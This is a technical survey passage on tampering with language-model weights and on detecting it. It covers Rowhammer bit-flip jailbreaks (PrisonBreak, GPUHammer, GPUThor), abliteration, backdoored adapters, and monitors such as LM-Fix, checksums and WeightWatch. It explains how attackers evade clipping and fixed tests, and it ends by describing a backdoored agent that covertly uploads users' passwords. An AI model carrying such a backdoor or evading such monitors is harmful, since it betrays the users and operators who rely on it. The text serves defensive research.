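In the earlier example, flipping the top exponent bit turned the weight −0.1094 into −7,168. The original weight equals −1.75 × 2<sup>−4</sup>. The 16-bit format stores the exponent plus 15, so −4 becomes 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11011, or 27, which stands for an exponent of 12. The new weight, −1.75 × 2<sup>12</sup>, is 65,536 times the original. Flipping the second exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by only 256.

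About 95% of the flips that PrisonBreak chose in software were in these two bits, with 31.5% in the top bit and 64% in the one below it. It chose the lower bit more often because flipping it changes the weight less, which does less damage to the model's writing. On the A6000, both cells the attack used changed the top bit.

The effect of a wrong weight also depends on the activation it multiplies. If a weight is off by $\Delta w$ and the activation is $x$, the layer's output is off by $x\,\Delta w$. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that the small model OPT-125M has one activation that reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight that multiplies this activation changes the layer's output roughly thirty times as much as the same error in a weight that multiplies a neighbour, and the single flips that wrecked the model were in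 weights that multiply this activation. An attacker can therefore change the model a great deal with a few well-chosen flips, or avoid the destructive ones so that nobody notices.

PrisonBreak lowered average accuracy on a set of ordinary benchmarks by 2.3 points when the bits were flipped in software and by 3.3 points when they were flipped in real memory, although Llama3-8B lost 6 points in the real-memory test. Routine quality monitoring would easily miss a loss of two or three points, because the score of a model that gets half of its questions right has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a 1,000-question test.

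Bit flips are easier to detect in the weights. A weight of −7,168 stands out in a matrix whose other entries are mostly fractions. Coalson and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest weight in each layer of three clean models and forced every weight back into its layer's range before each answer. This weight clipping cut average compliance from 87% to 10%, about the same as for the clean models. An attacker who anticipates the defence and uses only flips that keep weights within the range can bring compliance back up to 70%.

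An operator could also use the same recorded ranges to detect changes, since a weight outside its original range must have changed. But this check, like clipping, requires reading all the weights, and a checksum, which also reads them all, would catch changes that stay within the range too.

Limiting the activations instead of the weights did not reduce compliance, which stayed at 87%. The researchers tested a defence called Ranger, which learns the normal range of each layer's output from ordinary prompts and cuts off anything beyond it. Language models normally produce some very large activations, so the permitted range was probably too wide to exclude the effects of the flips.

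The refusal direction gave no clear sign of tampering either. In Vicuna-13B, the activations on harmful prompts lined up with that direction almost as closely after the flips as before, while abliteration brought the alignment to zero. In the last layer of Qwen2-7B, harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. The model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but answered them anyway. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips strengthen whatever leads the model to respond. This fits their finding that 28.5% of the chosen bits were in the attention layers' value matrices, which carry the content that a model passes on from earlier tokens. The evidence is thin because each measurement comes from a single model, but it gives an operator little reason to rely on activation scans to detect this kind of attack.

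### Flips in compressed models

Many services run quantized models, which store each weight in only eight or four bits. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) searched for damaging flips in three models stored in four formats. They made all the flips in software. The table gives the compliance rate after 25 flips and after 150.

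| Weight format | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 87%, 85% | 92%, 87% | 79%, 93% |
| 8-bit floating point | 13%, 57% | 17%, 67% | 3%, 1% |
| 8-bit integer | 52%, 86% | 32%, 80% | 26%, 74% |
| 4-bit integer | 84%, 85% | 81%, 81% | 42%, 85% |

The 8-bit formats slow the attack, and the 8-bit floating-point version of Llama-3-8B withstood it completely by this measure. The 4-bit models offered little protection. These figures come from one automatic judge, and judges can disagree widely. Another judge rated 60% of the answers from the same 8-bit Llama-3-8B as harmful before any bits were flipped.

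In integer formats, a bit flip also rarely produces the outlier that weight clipping relies on. The number 5 in an 8-bit integer format is 00000101, and flipping its first bit gives −123. That is a large change, but −123 is still well within the format's range of −128 to 127. Quantization usually scales each group of weights so that the largest one sits at the end of this range. A flipped weight therefore almost always lands within the group's original range, where a check for outliers can't detect it.

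Quantization can also make a temporary change permanent. When Zahran and colleagues converted jailbroken 16-bit models to the 8-bit formats, compliance hardly changed. Converting to four bits lowered compliance from 85% to 40% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 87% to 62% for Phi-4-mini. So an operator who quantizes a model from memory may save the flips in a new file, and reloading that file would not undo them. Operators can avoid this by converting from a verified file.

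### Comparing the output of a fixed test

A bit flip that barely affects a benchmark score still changes the numbers inside the model. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check a running model. When the operator loads the model, LM-Fix gives it a fixed test input and stores a reference for the output of the last layer, just before the model picks a word. Later it runs the same input again, compares the result with the reference, and treats any difference as a fault.

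LM-Fix can run its test at intervals or after every user prompt. In the second, stricter mode, the model writes its answer before the test runs, and the user receives the answer only if the test passes. The reference takes up less than a kilobyte.

The researchers flipped random single bits in ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, 500,000 times for each model. With a test input of 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% of the flips (in Llama 2 13B) and 99.8% (in Phi-4-mini). The test added between 1% and 7.7% to the time the model took to write up to 200 tokens. A longer test catches more but costs more:

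| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–29% |

The result with a single token is poor partly because of how attention works. The model uses two matrices, called query and key, to calculate how much attention to give each token. If there is only one token, it gets all the attention whatever the matrices contain, so a flip in either of them doesn't affect the output.

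Most of the flips that escape a 200-token test are in the lowest bits of a weight. Such a flip may change the weight by a tenth of a percent or less, and the change can disappear when the processor rounds a sum of thousands of terms. Tahmasivand and colleagues found that the undetected flips did not meaningfully affect how well the model predicts text. An attacker would not choose these flips for a jailbreak, because it needs large changes in few weights.

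Several flips are also harder to hide than one. If misses were independent, the chance of five random flips all escaping would be only about 6 in a million, even at the weakest 200-token detection rate. LM-Fix caught every PrisonBreak variant tested, with 5, 10, 20 and 25 flips, and the same numbers of flips chosen by Zahran and colleagues' method. All of these tests used Llama-3.2-3B in the 8-bit floating-point format. In Zahran and colleagues' own experiments, 25 flips did not raise that model's compliance, so the flips that LM-Fix detected in it may not have jailbroken it. Flips that do work on 16-bit models change the weights far more, so they should be easier to detect.

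The test can miss bit flips in the large table of weights where a language model looks up each input token. A test of 200 tokens uses at most 200 rows of this table, which may have more than 100,000. If the model uses the table only for input, flips in the other rows cannot affect the test, however long it is. PrisonBreak did not change these tables, but Liu and Chen mention another attack, TrojBits, that targets them.

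If a test always uses the same input, an attacker who knows it can also look for bit flips that leave the test's output unchanged. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) objects that a single input may not exercise some parts of the model, and that an attacker could exploit this. Keeping the input secret and replacing it from time to time would make such flips much harder to find, and would take almost no extra effort.

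### Why an exact comparison can raise false alarms

LM-Fix requires exactly the same numbers every time, so the rounding differences that complicate rerunning a service's answers can also trigger it. The 16-bit format has no number between 2,048 and 2,050, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice, one step at a time, still gives 2,048. But if the processor adds the two 1s together first, the result is 2,050. The order of addition can depend on how many requests the model is handling, the software version and the type of card.

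Tahmasivand and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) provide some encouraging evidence in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model 60 times without any faults, with between 1 and 32 requests at once, and every answer matched its reference word for word. But identical words are weaker evidence than identical numbers, since a tiny numerical difference usually leaves the most likely word unchanged. 60 clean runs are also compatible with a false-alarm rate of several percent. Even a rate of 0.01% would produce 100 false alarms a day for a service that tests the model after each of a million daily prompts.

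An operator can reduce false alarms by always running the test by itself, with the same software and settings, and by recording a new reference after each update. The operator can also tolerate small differences. This would miss more flips in low-order bits, but the large changes typical of a jailbreak should still exceed the tolerance. When an alarm occurs, the operator can find out whether it is genuine by repeating the test or comparing the weights' checksum.

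An output test can also detect faults that no check of the stored weights would find. If a bit flips in the processor's cache or a calculation goes wrong, the test's output may be wrong even though the weights in memory are still correct.

### Finding and repairing the damage

After an alarm, the simplest repair is to reload the model from a verified file. LM-Fix is a faster method for devices that would have to fetch the file over a slow connection. It compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer, narrows the search to particular rows and columns, and then solves for the original weights. Suppose a row of weights was 3, $w$ and 5 before the second weight was damaged, and the row's stored output for the test input (1, 2, 1) is 16. Then 3 + 2$w$ + 5 = 16, so $w$ must have been 4. To avoid rounding errors, LM-Fix treats the stored bits as whole numbers when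 it solves for the weights. It can restore up to 50 weights in a layer, needs 1.9–5% extra memory, and was more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model.

BitFlipScope focuses on locating a fault. If a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope runs both copies on the same prompts and compares their activations after each block of layers. The activations match until the damaged block, where they start to differ. BitFlipScope then finds the faulty part of the block, hashes the weight matrices there, and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ.

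When no clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope scales each block's contribution to between 60% and 140% of normal and measures how well the model answers a set of multiple-choice questions. Scaling a healthy block's contribution makes little difference, but the model gets markedly worse when a damaged block's contribution goes up and better when it goes down. Karamat and colleagues placed single flips in four blocks of a 3-billion-parameter model and four blocks of an 8-billion-parameter one, and the method picked the right block each time. It flagged nothing in a clean copy of the smaller model.

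However, these flips cut the smaller model's accuracy from 61% to 3.2% and the larger one's from 69% to 3.9%, which an operator could easily have noticed without a detector. PrisonBreak's flips typically lower accuracy by two or three points. Nobody has shown that turning blocks up and down would reveal those flips, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure refusals.

BitFlipScope's repair without a clean copy is also rough. It switches off the damaged block, which brought accuracy back to 51% and 56%. Karamat and colleagues did not test whether a model with a missing block still refuses harmful requests, so an operator who cares about refusals should reload the model instead.

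Automatic repair can do more harm than the faults it responds to. Liu and Chen tested RADAR, an older method that stores a short signature for every group of 512 weights and suppresses any group whose signature no longer matches. They flipped between about 860,000 and 15.7 million bits per run at random throughout four models, far more than a targeted attack would. Without protection, the model's language ability collapsed in at most 3.4% of runs. With RADAR, it collapsed in every run. The signatures detected the damage, but RADAR suppressed too many groups and did not restore their original weights.

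### What it costs to check every weight

A calculation shows that an ordinary checksum of the weights in memory is practical even for large language models. This contradicts Tahmasivand and colleagues, who say that language models have too many weights for older software checks to be practical, and Karamat and colleagues, who call a full comparison infeasible for large models.

A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the A6000 has a memory bandwidth of 768 gigabytes per second, and the 80-gigabyte A100, a data-center card, has 2,039. Reading all the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds on the A6000 and 8 on the A100. Real programs don't quite reach these peak rates, but even at half the speed, the read would take under 50 milliseconds on either card.

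| Where the check takes place | Speed | Time for 16 GB | Share of each minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 8 ms | 0.01% |
| On an A6000 | 768 GB/s | 21 ms | 0.03% |
| After copying the weights to the host over a PCIe 4.0 link | about 32 GB/s | 0.5 s | 0.8% |
| By a host program that hashes 1 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 16 s | 27% |

A model has to read nearly all its weights for every token it writes, so reading them once more should take about as long as writing one more token. In a 200-token reply, that adds 0.5% to the time. LM-Fix's measurements support this estimate. When Tahmasivand and colleagues ran their test with a single token on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it added 0.5%. A simple checksum needs no more arithmetic per weight than the model does, so it should take about as long as one token too. An operator could run a checksum after every reply and add less time than LM-Fix's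 200-token test added for most models.

In BitFlipScope, Karamat and colleagues object to fetching a complete clean model from storage or over a network and comparing it weight by weight. That can be slow, and the stored copy may itself be damaged. Their objection does not apply to a checksum recorded when the model was loaded, which takes up only a few bytes. The operator doesn't need to fetch anything unless the checksum fails to match. BitFlipScope's own method reduces 1.88 billion comparisons of weights to 16.8 million in one example, but the saving is smaller than it appears because the method first has to run both models, which means reading all the weights of each.

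Integer checksums avoid rounding errors. If the processor treats the stored bits as integers and lets the total wrap around at a fixed size, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. A mismatch then means that either something in memory has changed or the check itself went wrong, and the operator can rule out a faulty check by repeating it.

The type of checksum matters. One common type, exclusive-or (XOR), records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even. On the A6000, PrisonBreak flipped the top exponent bit of 20 weights in Llama2-13B. Because 20 is even, an XOR over all the 16-bit weights would be the same before and after the attack. An ordinary sum of the weights, read as integers, would have grown by 20 × 16,384, since each flip turned a 0 into a 1. A sum can also miss an attack if one flip adds exactly what another removes. Multiplying each weight by a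 secret random number before adding makes such cancellation very unlikely. Separate checksums for each matrix show which matrices were changed.

How often to check the weights depends on how fast an attacker can work. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, took about 30 minutes per model to make 50 attempts at placing a flip where it would do damage. Newer attacks are faster, so checking every minute, or after every reply in sensitive uses, seems reasonable. PrisonBreak relies on the model moving in memory between flips. Checking the weights whenever the model returns to the card would therefore be particularly useful.

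An attacker would find it difficult to undo the flips before a check. Lin and colleagues found eight weak cells, and each flipped in only one direction, six from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. Because a flipped cell ordinarily can't be flipped back, the altered weights remain until the operator reloads the model or something else overwrites them. But if the check runs only once an hour, a jailbroken model may answer requests for most of that hour.

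The card's memory also holds data that a check of the weights doesn't cover. When many users' prompts begin with the same instructions, the service usually stores the model's intermediate results for that shared beginning and reuses them. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in these stored results in software. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the answers remained fluent but often changed, and users couldn't have known without a clean answer to compare. The flips affected only prompts with the shared beginning, and the effect lasted as long as the results stayed in memory. The researchers propose verifying a checksum before each reuse, which catches any single flip and had a negligible effect on speed. They didn't test whether such flips can remove refusals, but a service that protects its weights has good reason to protect these results too.

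### Error-correcting memory as a shield and an alarm

Memory with error correction stores a few extra bits alongside each small group of data. In a common design, each extra bit records whether a certain selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. After a single flip, the combination of records that no longer match the data identifies the flipped bit, so the hardware can restore it. Two flips produce a combination that fits no single position, and the hardware reports an error that it can't correct. Three flips can produce the same combination as one flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and leaves four wrong ones.

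Error correction would have stopped the PrisonBreak attack on the A6000, because the attack flipped one isolated bit at a time. But graphics cards with GDDR memory, the type in the A6000, often run with error correction switched off. Lin and colleagues found that switching it on in that card uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Running a checksum every minute would add much less overhead, but it would only detect a flip after it had happened, while error correction prevents most flips from reaching the model.

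Error correction also produces evidence of bit flips, because the card counts the errors it corrects. An administrator can read the total with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool. Occasional errors are normal, but a sudden rise on one card suggests that its memory is failing or that someone is hammering it. In both cases, the operator should move the model elsewhere. On these cards, a single error that can't be corrected stops every program and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. The card then replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare.

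Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that the counter is unreliable under a heavy attack, because after a few thousand corrected errors it stops counting dependably and then largely stops rising. An operator should therefore watch how fast the count rises, and should not assume that a card with thousands of past errors is safe because its count is steady. Ordinary users can also read the counter, and the researchers used it to check whether their hammering was working.

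### Flips that get past error correction

GPUHammer found eight bit flips in four banks of an A6000 graphics card. One year later, GPUThor found an average of more than 14,000 per bank on the same type of card. Its attack hammers the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection. With error correction off, it produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

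PrisonBreak had only two suitable cells to work with. An attacker with thousands could choose from far more flips, including ones that keep a weight within its normal range. Weight clipping therefore looks less promising as a defence, but this doesn't affect how well a checksum works.

With so many flips, some fall close together. Lin and colleagues infer that the A6000 protects data in groups of 16 bytes, enough to hold eight 16-bit weights. In four banks on each of the four cards, they found 387 groups with two flips and 2 groups with three. The A5000 had 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three. Error correction was off at the time, so these are the errors it would have had to handle.

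The researchers repeated the experiment with error correction on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable it. In four banks, the A6000 reported 94 errors that it couldn't correct, or about one an hour. It also recorded one group with three flips as successfully corrected, although the data was still wrong, which made this a case of silent corruption.

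Lin and colleagues used these errors for two kinds of attack. The simpler one crashes the card repeatedly. In the other, they corrupted the tables that control which memory a program may use, and gained administrator rights on the host computer. Both the silent triple flip and double flips worked for this second attack. After a double flip, the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops all programs, and the decisive steps took less than one millisecond. An operator who relies on the crash as an alarm would therefore learn of the attack after it had succeeded.

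They did not jailbreak a model with error correction on. That would be considerably harder than taking over the computer, which needs only one well-placed error. PrisonBreak changed at least 19 weights in each model on real memory. With error correction on, each of these changes would require at least three flips in one group, and the hardware's mistaken correction would alter another bit that the attacker hadn't chosen. Triple flips are rare. The tested banks of the A5000 had two among about 94,000 flips. An attacker who hammered at random would also crash the card dozens of times for each silent error. An attacker can map the weak cells first without causing crashes, but this took about four days on the A6000 and produces corrected errors that an administrator could notice.

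GPUThor caused no flips on the A10, A30, L4, L40, a laptop RTX 3080, the RTX 4090 or the workstation cards of the later Ada generation. The earlier GPUHammer attack also failed on the A100. Some of these cards may have better protection, or the attack patterns may not suit them, so the results don't prove they are safe. Neither paper reports flips on the high-bandwidth memory that large data-center cards use. Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA in April 2026 and, at its request, withheld the findings until August 25, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

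An attacker with administrator rights doesn't need bit flips to change a model. They could overwrite any weight directly, replace the stored checksum with one that matches, or stop the check from running, so scans on the same computer can't be trusted. It is safer to keep the reference values on a second machine and send error counts and crash reports there as they occur, because an attacker who later takes over the first machine can't erase them.

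## Comparing the weights with the original

If an uploader describes a model as a fine-tune, the checker already knows that the weights have changed and needs to find out how. With a trusted copy of the original, the checker can subtract each original matrix from the matching matrix in the suspect model. The resulting weight difference contains only the changes made to the original.

Single entries of the weight difference contain little useful information, except for the outliers that bit flips leave. The relationships between entries are more informative, most clearly for abliteration.

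### Why abliteration leaves a single pattern

Suppose a matrix $W$ takes an input $x$ and writes $Wx$ into the model's running activations. Let $r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The number $r^\top Wx$ measures how far the output points along $r$. Abliteration subtracts exactly that part of the output:

$$W'x = Wx - r\,(r^\top Wx)$$

The same subtraction applies to every input, so it can be built into the matrix:

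$$W' = W - r r^\top W$$

Subtracting the original matrix from the suspect one therefore gives $-r r^\top W$. Since $r$ is a column and $r^\top W$ is a single row, every row of this difference is a multiple of $r^\top W$, so the difference has rank one.

Take $r = (1, 0)$ and a small matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad r r^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

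For the input (1, 1), the original matrix outputs (4, 6) and the edited one outputs (0, 6). For every input, the edited matrix outputs 0 in the first position, which this toy model used to represent refusal.

In a real model, the refusal direction doesn't line up with one position. With $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the same calculation gives

$$r r^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}2.04&2.28\\2.72&3.04\end{pmatrix}$$

All four weights change, but the second row of changes is exactly four thirds of the first. Abliterating a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change all 16.8 million of its weights, but one column and one row, 8,192 numbers in total, are enough to describe the change.

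### The rank-one energy fraction

To measure this regularity, a checker splits the difference into patterns. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each pattern responds to inputs along one direction, $v_i$, and writes its output along another, $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The number $\sigma_i$, called a singular value, is the strength of the pattern, and the strongest comes first. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The rank-one energy fraction is the strongest pattern's share of that total:

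$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

In the toy example, the squared entries of the difference add up to 3² + 1² = 10. There is only one pattern, so $\sigma_1^2$ is also 10 and the fraction is 1. A difference with two patterns of strengths 3 and 1 would have a fraction of 9/10, and one with 16 equally strong patterns would have a fraction of 1/16, or about 0.06. Purely random changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would give about 0.001.

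Hurtado calculates the fraction for the two matrices in each middle layer that write into the running activations, and averages the results. On public checkpoints, this average alone had an AUROC of 0.90. It also detected edits made with Heretic, which remove refusals along several directions at once, because several directions are still a small share of the thousands available.

Quantization can make the pattern hard to detect with this measure. A rough calculation, assuming a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with no special structure, suggests that rounding an abliterated model to 8 bits lowers the fraction from 1 to between 0.7 and 0.9. Rounding to 4 bits adds so much noise that the fraction falls to a few percent or less. The largest singular value would still be about three to six times the next largest, so comparing singular values makes more sense for a 4-bit copy.

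The fraction also doesn't measure the size of a change. A barely noticeable edit along one direction scores 1, as does a change to a single weight. And an owner who trains against the measure can spread a change over many patterns. The small model that Hurtado trained to evade the audit had a fraction of only 0.29.

Ordinary training can produce concentrated changes too. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows why in a simplified case where a matrix is trained on a single input $v$. Each training step adds a column vector multiplied by the same row $v^\top$, so the total change has rank one regardless of the number of steps. Real training data is more varied and produces more patterns. But a trigger that appears in every poisoned example acts somewhat like one repeated input, so a backdoor may leave a strong pattern of its own.

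### WeightWatch: looking for the changed directions in use

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor called WeightWatch on this idea. For each layer, it takes the weight differences for the same two kinds of matrix and keeps the output directions of the 20 strongest patterns in each, 40 directions in total. These directions are in the same space as the model's activations, so WeightWatch can compare the two while the model runs.

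The operator then runs the suspect model on many ordinary conversations. For every token, WeightWatch calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, separately for the user's tokens and the model's.

WeightWatch flags a new prompt if any token's similarity falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01. Suppose ordinary tokens have similarities between −0.05 and 0.12 along one direction, and a trigger produces 0.4. WeightWatch raises an alarm and, in its monitoring mode, widens the range to include 0.4. The same trigger might pass unnoticed the next time, so the operator has to act on the first alarm. WeightWatch can also subtract the flagged direction from the activations, which pushes the model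 back towards its original behavior.

False alarms become rarer as WeightWatch monitors more traffic. If conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the latest of $n$ sets a new high or low along one direction is $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a Llama 2 7B model. After about 45,000 conversations, this upper limit is roughly 5% for each kind of token. The measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same prompts.

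The main test used backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The table shows how many triggered prompts WeightWatch had flagged before the model began its answer and by the time it finished.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
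| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | The phrase "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning (15 checkpoints) | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
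| Poisoned reinforcement learning (5 models) | One fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The false-alarm rate for the fully fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models ranged from 0.1% to 1.3% on prompts from a different collection of chats. Even at these rates, a busy service would need an automatic second check.

The weakest result was for the adapter that responded to any of three words. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this is because two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the ranges. They trained a new adapter with three rare words, and the share of prompts flagged before the answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words explain only part of the problem.

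Some attackers on public hubs will train backdoors carelessly, and these may be harder to catch than well-made ones. In an earlier version of the experiment, the fully fine-tuned models wrote incoherently because of poor training data, and WeightWatch caught 99%, 56% and 73% of the triggered answers for the three kinds of trigger. After the researchers improved the data, it caught 100%, 100% and 93%.

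Looking at separate directions worked much better than measuring the total change in activations. On the five reinforcement-learning models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging prompts that produced unusually large differences between the suspect model's activations and the original's. This caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. It also flagged 39–85% of harmful prompts without a trigger, because safety training had changed the activations on those prompts too. BEAT, the prompt-scoring method, caught at most 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%.

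In one of these models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. The researchers had compared the model with the raw pretrained version, so most of the weight difference came from ordinary chat and safety training. A measure of the strongest direction alone, such as the rank-one energy fraction, would have missed the one that separated the prompts.

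### What WeightWatch reveals about other training

WeightWatch can also detect attempts to make a model forget something. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on three models. In a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, it flagged 91% of questions about them, with false alarms on 1.8% of ordinary chats. In a model trained to produce nonsense instead of harmful content, it flagged 95% of harmful requests, with 0.9% false alarms. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36% of the relevant questions, with 0.7% false alarms.

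This also makes WeightWatch useful to attackers. The researchers raised the second model's compliance with harmful test requests to 82% by removing the flagged directions from its activations and supplying the first words of its answers. Supplying the first words without removing the directions had no effect.

A checker can use the same directions to find out what a fine-tune was about. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models. For each direction, they collected the conversations that lined up with it most strongly and had another language model summarize what those conversations had in common. Refusals appeared in the summaries for 5.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's directions, 5.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's and 1.6% of OLMo 7B's. All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and about one in a thousand examples sampled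 from OLMo's public training data concerned Midjourney.

However, a topic's absence from the summaries is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Political content made up 2–4% of the sampled examples from OLMo's training data, but no direction's summary mentioned it. This method also can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

WeightWatch is also unsuited to plain abliteration, although Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this. The strongest output direction in the difference would be the refusal direction. But if the edit covers every matrix that writes into the activations, the edited model never writes along that direction, so the similarity stays near 0 for every prompt and never leaves its range. The rank-one energy fraction would reveal such a model at once.

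### Reading an adapter without running it

A separate adapter file contains the addition $\Delta W$ itself, so the checker doesn't have to subtract the original weights. Two research groups have tried to recognize poisoned adapters from $\Delta W$ alone, which would let a hub screen uploads without running them.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, which are five statistics for the change to each of the four attention matrices in one late layer. The statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the largest value's share of the sum of all singular values, how similar the singular values are in size, and whether a few entries in the matrix are much larger than the rest. A simple statistical classifier learns from labelled adapters how to combine the 20 numbers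 into a score.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. They tested each classifier on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, and all three classified every adapter correctly. But with only 50 clean adapters in each test, a classifier's actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

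Lelle used a simpler method on the prompt-filter adapters described earlier, each of which changes 196 matrices in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. He measured the size of each change, adjusted for the size of the matrix, and calculated how much these adjusted sizes varied across the adapter. This single number perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, and it takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor.

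The margin was narrow. In units of one ten-thousandth, the clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052, and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The gap of 0.010 between the groups is only about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters, so a fifth clean one could easily have scored in the poisoned range.

The separation also depended on training all the adapters the same way. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task from the same 546 examples, with or without some poisoned ones, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. When he changed only the rank, the old threshold missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Someone checking an adapter can read its rank from the settings file and adjust for it, but usually can't know how long a stranger trained it or on what data.

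The method failed on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the AUROC fell from 1.000 to about 0.65 with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The random starting point of the training affected the weights more than the poison did, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing, while four others separated the adapters perfectly. But that test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so a few successes among 19 related statistics are weak evidence.

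Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used more varied clean adapters, trained on eight public datasets for tasks from arithmetic to coding. But the test adapters came from four of those datasets, and the poisoned ones used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as in the classifier's training. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could avoid changing the one layer it examines.

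The two papers report different signs of a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned adapters concentrate their change in fewer patterns. In Lelle's adapters, measures of concentration detected poisoning little better than guessing (AUROCs of 0.52–0.64). The poisoned adapters instead had a slightly larger change, spread over many matrices.

Differences between the backdoors may explain this. In the first paper, the trigger makes the model output the word "HACKED". In the most heavily poisoned Llama adapters, the strongest pattern in one attention matrix pointed so clearly to this word that the researchers could read it off the weights, but they usually could not do so in the most lightly poisoned ones. Lelle's backdoor only changes the filter's verdict from hostile to harmless, and it works mainly in the part of each layer that processes every token separately, rather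 than in the attention matrices. When he replaced the output of one kind of matrix in that part, across four neighbouring layers, with that of a clean adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. A detector that checks only attention matrices might therefore miss such a backdoor.

Neither team tested adapters that remove refusals. Answering any harmful request is a much broader behavior than printing one word, so it may not leave the same statistics in the weights.

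### How far the weights moved

A checker who knows how a suspect model was trained can repeat the training without the suspected poison and see whether the suspect's weights moved further from the original than the retrained model's did. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SilentCall* on software agents that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor triggered a hidden action rather than a jailbreak. When the system date was in 2026, the agent carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's passwords and keys without mentioning it.

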